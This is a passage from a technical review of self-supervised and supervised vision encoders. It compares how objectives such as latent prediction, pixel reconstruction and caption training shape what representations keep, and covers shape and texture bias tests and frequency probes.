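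The argument so far assumes that features evolve separately, but one feature can help to predict another. A traffic light that changes colour at random is unpredictable, so under that assumption latent prediction should drop it, even though its colour can help to predict whether the cars will move. *Predictive Closure* (2026) reformulates the objective so that the value of a feature depends on which others the encoder keeps. Keeping the light adds an error on its own next colour, but lowers the total error if it reduces the error on the other features by more.

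The same paper tests this with artificial image sequences and an encoder too small to hold every feature. The more an unpredictable feature, such as the traffic light, helped to predict other features, the more accurately probes could read it. When features evolve independently, the account is consistent with the earlier results. It also implies that latent prediction may well keep an unpredictable cause if it has predictable effects, contrary to the common summary that latent prediction discards anything unpredictable.

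### The case for evenly spread representations

These results concern which features enter a representation. The LeJEPA paper addresses how a representation should arrange them when the later tasks are unknown. It concludes that they should follow an isotropic Gaussian, the round cloud that its penalty pushes them toward. The argument makes assumptions about the probe but does not assume that the encoder is linear.

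Balestriero and LeCun compare linear probes on two representations with the same information and the same total variance, one spread evenly across directions and the other unevenly. If the fit doesn't penalise large weights, the uncertainty in the probe's weights is proportional to the sum of $1/s_k$, where $s_k$ is the variance along direction $k$. With two directions of variance 1, the sum is 2. With variances of 1.9 and 0.1, it is about 10.5, so the fitted weights vary about five times as much from one training sample to the next. If the fit does penalise large weights, there is always some task on which the uneven representation gives a more biased answer, because the penalty shrinks the contribution of low-variance directions the most and the task may depend on one of them.

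That argument only requires equal variances. The argument for a Gaussian shape comes from nonlinear probes that average the labels of nearby examples. Where the density of examples changes steeply, most neighbours lie on one side of the query and bias the average. For a given overall spread, the isotropic Gaussian uniquely minimises this bias for nearest-neighbour and kernel probes, under some smoothness conditions. Both arguments are about choosing a distribution that is safe when the tasks are unknown. An engineer who knows the task would want more variance in the directions that matter for it.

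LeJEPA pushes an encoder's outputs towards this shape by projecting them onto random lines and comparing the distribution along each line with a bell curve. It needs only a few lines at a time because it draws new ones at every step. In one test, 16 new lines per step worked better than thousands of fixed ones. One encoder could meet this requirement by representing depth and position, and another by representing textures, so the prediction task still has to determine what the encoder represents.

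The outputs can also form a round cloud where the loss acts without forming one at the encoder. Like SimCLR, many joint-embedding methods train an extra network on top of the encoder and then discard it. In *λ-JEPA*, Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026) find that under LeJEPA and similar methods the output of this network can have high rank, meaning that it varies in many directions, while the encoder's output varies in few. In their small example, the encoder outputs $(X, 0)$, where $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, so all variation lies along one line. If the extra network maps this to $(X, |X|)$, the result has variance in two uncorrelated directions, and a check of the extra network's output would find nothing wrong.

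To counter low rank, Demirel and colleagues penalize the encoder's output directly. Their penalty includes the term $-\log\det(C_h)$, where $C_h$ is the covariance of that output. The term grows without limit as the variance in any direction approaches zero. They prove that a penalty of this type prevents collapse in a two-layer linear network, but for deep networks they rely on experiments. In those experiments, their method improves on LeJEPA on ImageNet and in average linear-probe accuracy over eight other image datasets. The penalty changes more than the rank, so the gain is only indirect evidence that low rank was the problem.

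### Labels and neural collapse

Supervised training, by contrast, tends to pull the representations of images in the same class together. Cross-entropy can keep falling after a classifier gets every training image right, because it reaches zero only when the correct class has probability 1. Two photographs of foxes have the same ideal output, so a difference between their representations can't lower the loss and may leave one of them with a higher loss than necessary. If the size of the weights and representations is limited, the loss is lowest when all images of a class share one point and the classes are as far apart as possible.

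Researchers call this neural collapse. Balestriero and LeCun, citing Papyan and colleagues (2020), note that its degree in supervised learning depends on the number of classes. In the ideal form, $M$ equally common classes sit at the corners of a regular figure centered on their common average, with a cosine similarity of $-1/(M-1)$ between any two. Three classes lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, while a thousand classes are nearly at right angles to each other and span 999 dimensions. The Base vision transformer, with 768, has too few dimensions for the thousand-class figure, so with ImageNet labels it could only approximate it.

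A fully collapsed representation contains only the class. It discards the pose, distance and background that differ between photographs of foxes, so by the conditional-mean argument, a probe for distance can do no better than predict the average distance for the class. This extreme case applies to the last layer and the training images, after training has continued well past the point where the classifier stops making mistakes. Earlier layers can keep what the last layer loses, and representations of images outside the training set still vary within each class. Neural collapse appears in deep nonlinear networks, but the proofs usually treat the final representations as points that training can move anywhere, which leaves out the encoder that computes them.

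## Training experiments that change the objective and hold the rest fixed

The theory predicts that networks trained on the same images with different objectives will keep different information. To test this on working vision models, researchers have to train their own networks and hold the images, architecture and amount of training fixed, because a difference in any of these can change a result as much as a difference in the objective.

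*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with the objective fixed, the choice of training data can determine whether a model looks much better at recognition or at depth estimation. Yang, Li and colleagues trained a pixel-prediction model called Pixio on several image collections, each time for about 5 billion images counting repeats. After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, a nearest-neighbour probe found the right ImageNet class 77.2% of the time, and a depth estimator built on the encoder had a typical error of 0.395 metres on indoor scenes. After training on 2 billion web images, the accuracy was 59.5% and the depth error was 0.321 metres.

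No comparison can hold everything fixed, because each objective needs its own settings. CLIP learns to match images to captions within a batch, so a small batch gives it fewer wrong answers to rule out, which makes the task easier and less informative. DINOv2 processes several crops of every image, so training it and CLIP on the same number of images can take different amounts of computation. Researchers can give both methods identical settings, which may suit one better than the other, or use each method's published recipe, which leaves some settings different.

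### Captions against images alone

Encoders trained with captions, such as CLIP, usually do better than image-only encoders when connected to a language model to answer questions about pictures. But CLIP models have also had far more training data, so the captions may not be the reason. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations by training DINOv2 and CLIP on the same 2 billion web images and giving the captions only to CLIP. They trained vision transformers with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 billion weights under each objective. They followed each method's recipe, so the batch size was 3,072 for DINOv2 and 32,768 for CLIP.

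To test an encoder, they froze it and attached it to Llama-3 8B, a language model, through a small adapter. They trained the adapter and the language model to answer questions, then scored the combination on 16 benchmarks in four groups. Averaging the benchmarks within each group gives these scores:

| Questions about | DINOv2, 1B | CLIP, 1B | DINOv2, 7B | CLIP, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General content | 71.1 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 73.0 |
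| Knowledge | 46.1 | 46.2 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Text and charts | 23.3 | 36.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| Visual detail and layout | 55.6 | 54.2 | 61.5 | 55.4 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 53.0 |

CLIP's early lead came almost entirely from text and charts. Its average score hardly changed with model size, while the image-only model improved in every group of benchmarks and overtook it at 5 billion weights. The image-only model's final lead of 0.9 points is small, given that CLIP's score on MathVista, one of the 16 benchmarks, went from 12.7 to 20.1 to 11.8 over the three smallest models. Its lead on visual detail and layout is more reliable, growing from 1.4 points at 2 billion weights to 3.3, 5.0 and about 6 points at the larger sizes. This fits the theory, because CLIP's encoder needs only the information that helps match an image to its caption, and web captions seldom include details such as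 which of two chairs is closer.

When the 7-billion-weight image-only model processed 8 billion images during training instead of 2 billion, its score on text and charts rose from 31.4 to 39.4, closing the gap with a CLIP model of the same size and training length. Fan and colleagues suspected that the model was learning from the writing that appears in many web images. They used a small vision-language model to select the 1.3% of images in the collection that contained charts, tables or documents, then trained a 2-billion-weight DINOv2 on them for about 77 passes, or 2 billion images in total. Its score on text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4, compared with 36.1 for CLIP trained on the unfiltered collection. This shows that choosing the right images can help more than adding captions, but it doesn't favour either objective, because CLIP wasn't trained on the filtered images.

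Fan and colleagues also trained MAE on the same images, which allows a direct comparison of pixel targets with representation targets. At 5 billion weights, MAE scored higher than DINOv2 on text and charts (32.7 against 30.2) and lower on visual detail and layout (56.6 against 59.8). MAE's lead on text and charts may be due to the pixel loss, which penalises errors in the thin, high-contrast strokes that make up letters. At 1 billion weights, the two had almost the same average, 49.2 for MAE and 49.0 for DINOv2. MAE usually does much worse than DINOv2 on linear probes, but here the adapter and the language model could both learn to use its representation.

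A smaller experiment matches the training settings more closely. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO with the Base vision transformer on the same 10 million images for 20 passes, using the same optimiser and learning rate. Linear probes reached nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. CLIP was far better at telling car models apart (74.7% against 54.1%) and better at bird species (52.3% against 43.0%). Liu and colleagues conclude that language helps with fine distinctions, but DINO was slightly better on flowers (80.7% against 78.7%). The benefit may depend on how often captions name the category, and they probably name car models often.

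When Liu and colleagues attached both encoders to a language model, CLIP's only large advantage was again in reading text within images, where it scored 47.5% and DINO scored 40.0%. In this test, having captions mattered more than exactly how the loss used them. Ordinary CLIP averaged 41.4%, compared with 40.8% for a version whose loss judges each image-caption pair separately and 40.5% for a version with a pretrained language model as the text encoder.

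### Patch detail in long training

The longer training that improved the image-only model's reading made it worse at segmentation, which means assigning a class to every pixel, and at estimating indoor depth. Fan and colleagues tested the frozen encoder with linear probes as the number of training images rose from 2 billion to 8 billion. ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 86.0% to 86.5%, but the segmentation score fell from 49.1 to 42.1 and the depth error rose from 0.380 to 0.491. When the depth probe used four layers instead of only the last one, the error rose much less, from 0.339 to 0.376, so earlier layers probably kept some of the detail missing from the last layer.

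Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) dealt with the same decline in *DINOv3*, the successor to DINOv2. During long training, the model keeps improving on the image-level part of the objective, but its patch tokens become more like the class token and therefore more like each other. A patch of dog and a patch of grass from the same photograph end up with similar vectors, which doesn't hurt image classification but makes the dog's outline hard to find.

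Their remedy is Gram anchoring. A Gram matrix lists the dot product of every pair of vectors in a set, and for vectors of length 1 it is a table of their cosine similarities. With $X_S$ for the current model's patch vectors, one per row, and $X_G$ for those of a copy saved earlier in training, before the patches had deteriorated, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2.$$

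In an image with two dog patches and one grass patch, the earlier copy might give the dog patches identical vectors and the grass patch a vector at right angles to them, so the similarity between dog and grass is 0. If that similarity has risen to 0.8 in the current model, four entries of the matrix are off by 0.8, because each of the two dog-grass pairs appears twice, and the loss is 4 × 0.64 = 2.56. Rotating all the vectors together would leave the loss unchanged, since it doesn't alter any dot product. The term constrains the similarities between patches but not the vectors themselves, so the encoder can keep improving its image-level representation. Siméoni and colleagues add the term late in training and find that it restores patch detail that has already decayed. The architecture could therefore represent this detail all along, but the original objective did too little to preserve it.

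### Pixel prediction with a better recipe

Pixio is the best recent evidence that some of MAE's weakness on ImageNet probes came from its design. Yang and colleagues kept MAE's pixel target and changed other parts. MAE's weak results also seem consistent with the linear theory of reconstruction, which suggests that pixels are a poor target for recognition.

They started from the observation that MAE's most useful representation comes before the end of its encoder, and can appear as early as layer 20 of 32. Like He and colleagues, they suspected that the shallow decoder was the cause, so they deepened it from 8 layers to 32. They also hid larger blocks of neighbouring patches, which are harder to fill in by copying, and gave the encoder several class tokens instead of one.

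Yang and colleagues trained the original MAE and Pixio, the revised version, on the same 2 billion web images. With Pixio, nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet rose from 37.9% to 59.5%, the segmentation score rose from 37.2 to 46.8, and the indoor depth error fell from 0.392 to 0.321 metres. The data may favour Pixio a little, because the researchers selected images partly by how badly an earlier Pixio model reconstructed them. This selection can't account for the whole improvement, since Pixio reached 54.2% on ImageNet without it.

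Experiments on a public collection of 13 million images measured what each change contributed. Deepening the decoder alone raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8%. Hiding blocks of 2 by 2 patches instead of single patches raised accuracy by 19 points and reduced the depth error from 0.431 to 0.362. Blocks of 8 by 8 patches, each covering a quarter of the image, gave poor results. The conditional-mean argument may explain this, since the visible part of the image does little to determine what such a large block contains.

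Yang and colleagues also compared a Pixio encoder of 631 million weights with a DINOv3 encoder of 841 million, both smaller copies of much larger models. With a linear probe for depth, Pixio's error was 0.366 metres indoors and 3.49 metres on street scenes, compared with 0.559 and 4.94 metres for DINOv3. The two scored almost the same on segmentation, at 50.2 for Pixio and 50.3 for DINOv3, and DINOv3 was ahead on ImageNet with a linear probe. When the researchers trained the whole network for depth estimation instead of freezing the encoder, Pixio was slightly ahead indoors and slightly behind on street scenes. Both encoders therefore seem to be good starting points for depth estimation, but depth is easier to read from Pixio's frozen representation.

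This comparison is not matched, because the training images differ. Repeated ImageNet photographs made up about 10% of DINOv3's training images, which probably helps it on ImageNet. The comparison can't establish that pixels are the better target for depth, but it does show that pixel training can compete. The pattern agrees with the linear theory, which predicts that reconstruction is worse for naming the main object but not for judging the layout of a scene.

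### Predicting the next patch's embedding

Some targets lie between pixels and the output of a deep encoder. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners*, use the patch's embedding, the vector that a vision transformer's learned matrix makes from the pixels before the first layer. Their model, NEPA, goes through the patches in order and predicts each embedding from the earlier ones. With $z_t$ for the embedding of patch $t$ and $\hat z_t$ for the prediction, both scaled to length 1, the loss is

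$$L = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathrm{sg}(z_t)\cdot \hat z_t.$$

Without the stop-gradient, NEPA's loss fell to −1, its lowest possible value, because all the embeddings had become the same. Letting each patch attend to later patches as well as earlier ones reduced accuracy after fine-tuning from 76.8% to 73.6%. In a longer run, masking 60% of the inputs reduced it from 78.2% to 75.7%. Masking helps MAE by making its task harder, but NEPA already has to predict patches it has not seen, so masking only removes context.

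After full training on ImageNet and fine-tuning, NEPA's Base model reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for MAE. That lead is smaller than the gain from scheduling the learning rates of different layers during fine-tuning, which raised NEPA from 83.0% to 83.8%. NEPA's Large model reached 85.3% with half as many passes through the data as MAE, which reached 85.6%. NEPA also uses several newer architectural components, but Xu and colleagues added three of them to MAE and found no improvement, so these are unlikely to have hidden an advantage for MAE.

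NEPA's accuracy is much lower with linear probes than after fine-tuning. On the frozen Base model, the probes reached 11.3% with the last output vector and 14.1% with the average of all output vectors. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the training target. They explain that the output has to resemble an embedding only one linear step away from pixels, so the last layer contains little usable information about object class. Fine-tuning can adapt the network's inner layers to a new purpose. Linear probes alone would therefore suggest that NEPA had learned almost nothing about objects, even though its fine-tuned results are comparable to MAE's.

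### A frozen teacher trained on pixels

In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced V-JEPA's slow-moving target encoder with a fixed one. Their method, SALT, first trains a teacher to reconstruct the hidden pixels of video clips. It then freezes the teacher and trains a student to predict the teacher's representations of hidden regions. The student can't minimise its loss by collapsing to the same representation for every clip, because the frozen targets differ from clip to clip.

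Li and colleagues trained SALT and V-JEPA 2 on the same 3.6 million videos, with the same batch size and a 300-million-weight encoder. Each method ran for 240,000 steps, including 80,000 for SALT's teacher. SALT averaged 2.3 points higher than V-JEPA 2 across six benchmarks. On Something-Something, a set of short clips of hand movements, SALT scored 74.9% and V-JEPA 2 scored 68.2%. At the next model size, the scores were 75.4% and 73.4%, so the smaller V-JEPA 2 run may have been unusually weak, and the 2-point gap is probably a better guide to the size of the effect.

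With a moving target encoder, an unpredictable detail that the encoder drops also disappears from the target. A frozen teacher's targets, however, still contain whatever it learned from pixels. SALT's student learned from a frozen teacher and did at least as well, so latent prediction does not need a moving target to produce good representations. The student can still leave out details that cannot be predicted from the visible input.

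Better teachers did not reliably produce better students. Students with 300 million weights and students with 2 billion both did best with a 300-million-weight teacher, even though larger teachers were available. When 240,000 training steps were divided between teacher and student, the best split gave the teacher only 40,000. Li and colleagues don't know what makes a good teacher, and neither the teacher's loss nor the number of directions in which its representation varied predicted the student's accuracy. Students outperformed teachers of the same size or smaller, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the target, because each student also benefited from its teacher's training. The method does show that the two kinds of target can work in sequence, with pixel prediction providing a stable starting point and latent prediction improving on it.

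### Predictor width

*Shared Is Not Enough* (Kakati, 2026) tests whether the size of I-JEPA's predictor, a small network that engineers discard after training, affects what the encoder learns. The experiment uses simulated images of particles hitting a block of lead. Each particle deposits its energy in a spreading pattern called a shower. The simulator records the true position, energy and shape of every shower, so a probe's error can be measured against exact values.

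For each training pair, the simulator drew two images of the same showers with separate random noise, so the shape was identical in both but each image showed it imperfectly. Kakati trained I-JEPA, SimCLR and BYOL on the same pairs, with the same small encoder architecture (0.7 million weights) and the same training budget. A probe then estimated each shower's shape from the frozen encoder. The probe's score is the fraction of error it removes compared with always guessing the middle value.

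The probe removed about 9% of the error with I-JEPA when the predictor was half as wide and half as deep as the encoder, the proportions that the original I-JEPA uses for its Base model. It removed 23% with SimCLR and about the same with BYOL. Widening I-JEPA's predictor to match the encoder raised the reduction to 35%, and in all six training runs this version scored above every SimCLR and BYOL encoder. A deeper predictor also helped, but only three of its six runs reached the level of the wider one. Comparing the methods with only one predictor size would have made a difference that depended on that setting look like an effect of the objective.

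SimCLR scored below the default I-JEPA early in training but overtook it later, as I-JEPA's readability declined. I-JEPA with the larger predictors showed no lasting decline. Kakati hypothesises that a small predictor favours representations that are easy to predict over ones that retain information appearing only faintly in each image. In the I-JEPA paper's tests on photographs, a narrower predictor did better, so the best width probably depends on the task. Nobody has yet shown the same effect for a known factor in natural images.

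Pixel prediction kept much more of the shape information. When I-JEPA and MAE both learned from single images, the probe removed about 43% of the error with MAE and about 4% with I-JEPA. A shower's shape affects how bright each pixel is, so keeping shape information helps an encoder lower a pixel loss. The two methods also used different masks and decoders, but such a large gap is hard to reconcile with the general claim that pixel training produces uninformative representations.

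### From scores to features

Untrained encoders with random weights did better than all of these. Kakati's probe reduced the error by about 47% on them, roughly the same as on raw image patches. Random layers mix up an image without selectively discarding much, while training reorganises the information around the objective. The probe can't show whether training removed the shape information or only made it harder to read.

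Kakati also measured sensitivity to shape without a probe. The simulator redrew each shower's shape and kept the rest of the image, including the noise, the same. Kakati then measured how far the representation moved relative to the distance between unrelated images. Movement and probe scores both rose as the predictor grew, but they did not always rise together across training conditions. Representations from I-JEPA encoders trained on images in which every shower had the same shape moved more than those from encoders trained on varied shapes, yet probe scores for shape were about the same. An encoder can therefore respond strongly to a property without arranging it in a form that a probe can use.

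Benchmark scores are even harder to interpret, because a single answer can depend on many properties of the image. When Fan and colleagues trained on documents and charts alone, their model's score on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, rose from 23.3 to 47.5. The encoder may have learned the shapes of letters, the layout of axes and bars, or both, but the score doesn't show which. To find out, researchers would need charts in which the lettering changes but the layout stays fixed, or an ablation that removes only one of these kinds of information from the encoder.

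## Tests with altered images: shape, texture and spatial frequency

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a property of an image by changing only that property and checking whether the model's output changes. A probe alone can't establish this. If a classifier still labels a photograph "cat" after the fur has been smoothed away, the fur's texture was not necessary for that label. Changing one property at a time is difficult, however. The blur and pixelation in the corruption test of MAE, DINO and BYOL, for instance, damage both outlines and surfaces.

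### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known test puts shape and texture in conflict, using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made these images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks). They used style transfer, which adjusts an image until a trained network's responses match one photograph in layout and another in overall statistics. Those statistics record which features occur together but not where, so they capture the texture of the elephant's skin but not its outline.

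A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave a photograph of a cat a 71.1% probability of being a tabby. For a version of the photograph in which the cat had elephant skin, the network's top answer was Indian elephant, at 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

The usual score is the shape bias. With $N_s$ for the number of images that a model classifies by shape and $N_t$ for the number it classifies by texture,

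$$B = \frac{N_s}{N_s + N_t}.$$

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested a ResNet-50 that named the shape's category for 11.7% of such images and the texture's for 48.4%. Its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. This score excludes the remaining 39.9% of images, for which the network's answer matched neither category. Papers also differ in how they average scores. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, uses the median of the categories' separate scores.

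Geirhos and colleagues showed 1,280 of these images, from 16 categories, to people and to four convolutional networks. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while the networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. All four networks had correctly classified the original photographs, in which the objects had their normal textures.

### Training images, augmentation and objective

The same architecture and objective can produce the opposite bias, toward shape, when the training images change. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. This fits the theory that a classifier's encoder needs only the information that changes the class probabilities. Small areas of ordinary ImageNet photographs contain plenty of that information.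 A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70% of the ordinary photographs. A similar network trained and tested on repainted images reached 10%.

Hermann and colleagues compared the effects of data augmentation and training objective. The standard random crop can contain as little as 8% of a photograph and often cuts out most of the object's outline. Training on the centre of each photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. A combination of larger crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%.

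Changing the objective had a smaller effect. Hermann and colleagues compared supervised training with several self-supervised objectives, including SimCLR and predicting how far an image had been rotated. Some raised the shape bias and others lowered it, but every objective produced a model that favoured texture. Self-supervised encoders don't output category labels, so the researchers froze the convolutional layers and trained new classification layers on top. The measured bias therefore depends partly on what those new layers learned to use. Hermann and colleagues also found more shape information in a network's later layers than its classifications reflected, so classifying by texture doesn't mean that the encoder has discarded shape.

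### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the original interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the transferred texture keeps colour and fragments of contour, and that it fills the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons of the categories, which may have steered them towards shape.

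Their alternative is to weaken one property of an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy suffers. Cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts as well. A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges reduces texture, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. Burgert and colleagues tested 20 people and 12 models on 800 photographs, with written category names instead of icons. These are some of the scores, in percent:

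| Change to the image | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | Vision transformer, labels | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 shuffle | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | 93.0 | 95.9 |
| 6 by 6 shuffle | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 | 63.6 | 75.8 |
| Texture smoothed | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| Colour removed | 99.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.7 | 98.4 |

The paper labels the same figures as accuracy relative to the original photographs in one place and as plain accuracy in another. For these models, the two measures differ by up to about 7 points.

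The pieces in a 6 by 6 shuffle are about 37 pixels wide, large enough to contain recognisable fur or brick. A network that relied on texture alone should still have performed well, but the basic ResNet-50 fell to 27.6%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, meaning the structure of an object's parts.

The experiment is good evidence against pure texture recognition, but weaker evidence about which cue matters more, because the smoothing and shuffling were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds edges between pieces that no natural photograph contains. The scoring counted an answer only if the model gave it a probability above 50%. Counting the top answer instead raises the basic ResNet-50's score from 27.6% to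 36.1%, but doesn't change the overall pattern.

A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence, but this selection probably doesn't explain the result. Across all of ImageNet, 88% of classes lost more accuracy from the 6 by 6 shuffle than from smoothing.

The two experiments are compatible. Cue conflict tests which property determines a classifier's answer when two properties indicate different classes, while suppression tests which property the classifier needs to classify images correctly. A network could classify the altered cat as an elephant and still need ears and legs to recognise animals in ordinary photographs.

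Burgert and colleagues suggest that training with captions explains why CLIP's scores are so close to people's. But DeiT, a transformer of the same size as CLIP trained on labels with a different recipe, scored 73.0% on the 6 by 6 shuffle, only 2.8 points below CLIP. The modern training recipe also more than doubled ResNet-50's score without any captions.

### Measuring shape separately

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise because a model has become worse at recognising texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures, which has the same 80% shape bias as a model that recognises 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. They also found that people often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image contained. Agreement between participants was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance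 and 1 is perfect.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, scores shape and texture separately, using images designed to isolate each cue. Each image's score is one divided by the rank of the correct class among the model's predictions, so a correct class ranked fourth scores 0.25. By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 used the two cues almost equally, with texture making up 0.49 of its combined score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Three ResNet-50s trained to match augmented views were significantly more biased toward shape than the baseline, a difference that had not appeared on the cue-conflict images. OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DINOv2 were also biased toward shape. Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark partly by checking that each training method had the effect they expected, so the result for view matching is less independent than it looks.

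Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested models on pairs of pictures that can't be told apart by texture. They used a diffusion model to paint 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A vision model gets credit only if it names both animals correctly. Random guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1.2% of the time.

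A Base vision transformer trained on labels succeeded on 23.6% of pairs. SigLIP, a caption-trained model whose loss is computed separately for each image-caption pair, succeeded on 77.8% with an encoder of the same size and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. DINOv2's Base model, which trained without captions, reached 61.1%, so captions aren't necessary for a high score. But SigLIP and DINOv2 also learned from much larger datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

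Training on repainted images greatly increased shape bias but had little effect on the anagram score. The networks probably became less dependent on texture without getting much better at combining parts into a whole.

To find where in a network this combination happens, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one layer of DINOv2 at a time, so that each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away. In the middle layers, this sharply reduced the anagram score. Restricting attention to more distant patches instead had little effect. The label-trained transformer depended less on long-range attention.

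### Contrastive, masked and generative training

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. A smooth sky has mostly low frequencies, while fur and gravel have many high ones. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) report that vision transformers use low-frequency signals in their representations after contrastive training and high-frequency signals after masked-image training. They associate low frequencies with shape and high frequencies with texture, and conclude that contrastive models are more shape-oriented. They also find that attention in contrastive models captures longer-range patterns, especially in later layers, but becomes so similar across patches that performance suffers on tasks that require local detail.

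Joint-embedding models probably prefer shape because their training favours features that are consistent across views, and blurred and recoloured views agree more in overall layout than in fine detail. If so, the preference comes largely from the augmentations, which is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' results. However, spatial frequency corresponds only roughly to shape or texture, because a sharp outline also contains high frequencies.

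*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), which tested 25 encoders, complicates the description of masked-image models as texture-oriented. The researchers trained linear probes on photographs to distinguish patches of the main object from patches of background, then tested the probes on copies of the photographs with random textures or colours. Most probes remained accurate, so the separation did not depend mainly on the original textures. Masked-image models did best overall and label-trained models did worst, although the label-trained DeiT III was a clear exception.

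These groups don't correspond exactly to training objectives. The masked-image group included MAE, but also EVA-02, which predicts CLIP's representations instead of pixels, and BEiT-3, which was also trained on text and labels. The test also measures what a probe can extract from an encoder's representations. An encoder could use shape to separate an animal from its background, while a classifier built on it uses fur to identify the animal.

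Image generators have shown some of the strongest shape biases. A diffusion model can serve as a classifier by the method described in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023). The procedure adds noise to an image, has the model estimate that noise once for each candidate caption $c$, and chooses the caption that gives the smallest average error:

$$\hat c = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\varepsilon(x_a, a, c) - \varepsilon \rVert^2$$

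The model classifies the cat with elephant skin as "cat" if that caption helps it estimate the noise more accurately than "elephant" does.

*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports shape biases of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, compared with 96% for people. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which are trained on noisy images. This may contribute to their shape bias, since adding noise during training also raised the shape bias of Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 30.7%. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Parti generates an image as a sequence of tokens and has no denoising objective.

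The three generators' scores count against the idea that predicting image content necessarily leads to texture-based decisions. They don't isolate the effect of a generative objective, because all three generators learned from captions and classify by a different procedure from an ordinary network.

### Frequency content by layer

Altered images show what affects a model's final answer, but not which layers contain the information. To locate it, researchers can look for individual units that respond to curves or textures, or measure a whole layer at once. *Beyond Compression* (Kitessa and Zhao, 2026) uses the whole-layer approach to measure spatial frequency information in CLIP and DINOv2, with unaltered photographs.

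They converted each photograph to greyscale and used a Fourier transform to split it into waves of different frequencies. They grouped these into 12 bands and calculated each band's share of the total energy, leaving out the image's average brightness. If one photograph has 60% of its energy in the lowest band and another has 30%, a probe should be able to predict the difference from their representations. Kitessa and Zhao fitted a linear probe for each band on 8,000 images and tested it on another 2,000. The score, which they call spectral accessibility, is the correlation between predicted and true energy shares. On ImageNet, the averages over all bands were:

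| Stage | CLIP, Large | DINOv2, Base |
|---|---|---|
| Patch embeddings, averaged | 0.331 | 0.375 |
| Middle layer | 0.714 | 0.754 |
| Last layer | 0.520 | 0.595 |
| Output | 0.518 | 0.508 |

In both models, linear probes recovered frequency content best from the middle layer, and this held for every band. Averaging the patch embeddings cancels much of the fine variation between patches, and a linear probe can't recover what is lost, so the low scores for the embeddings don't mean that the information was missing from the network at that stage.

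CLIP produces its output with a learned matrix that shortens the last layer's vector from 1,024 numbers to 768. To check whether this matrix suppresses particular frequencies, Kitessa and Zhao compared it with 20 random projections to the same length. The learned matrix lost about as much as the random ones in every frequency band, so training had not made it suppress particular frequencies.

In DINOv2, the average score fell by about 15% between the last layer and the output, although both vectors have 768 numbers. The drop was largest at low to middle frequencies. DINOv2's last-layer score comes from the average of all patch tokens and its output score from the class token, whereas both of CLIP's scores come from the class token. Any similar difference between CLIP's patches and its class token would therefore not appear in the results, so this comparison is not evidence that self-distillation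 suppresses more than caption training does.

The energy shares also don't show where in the image each frequency occurs. A photograph of gravel and one of a leafless tree could have similar shares, so we can't tell from a drop in the score whether the encoder has lost information about texture or outlines.

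## Probes of frozen models: similarity, depth and surfaces

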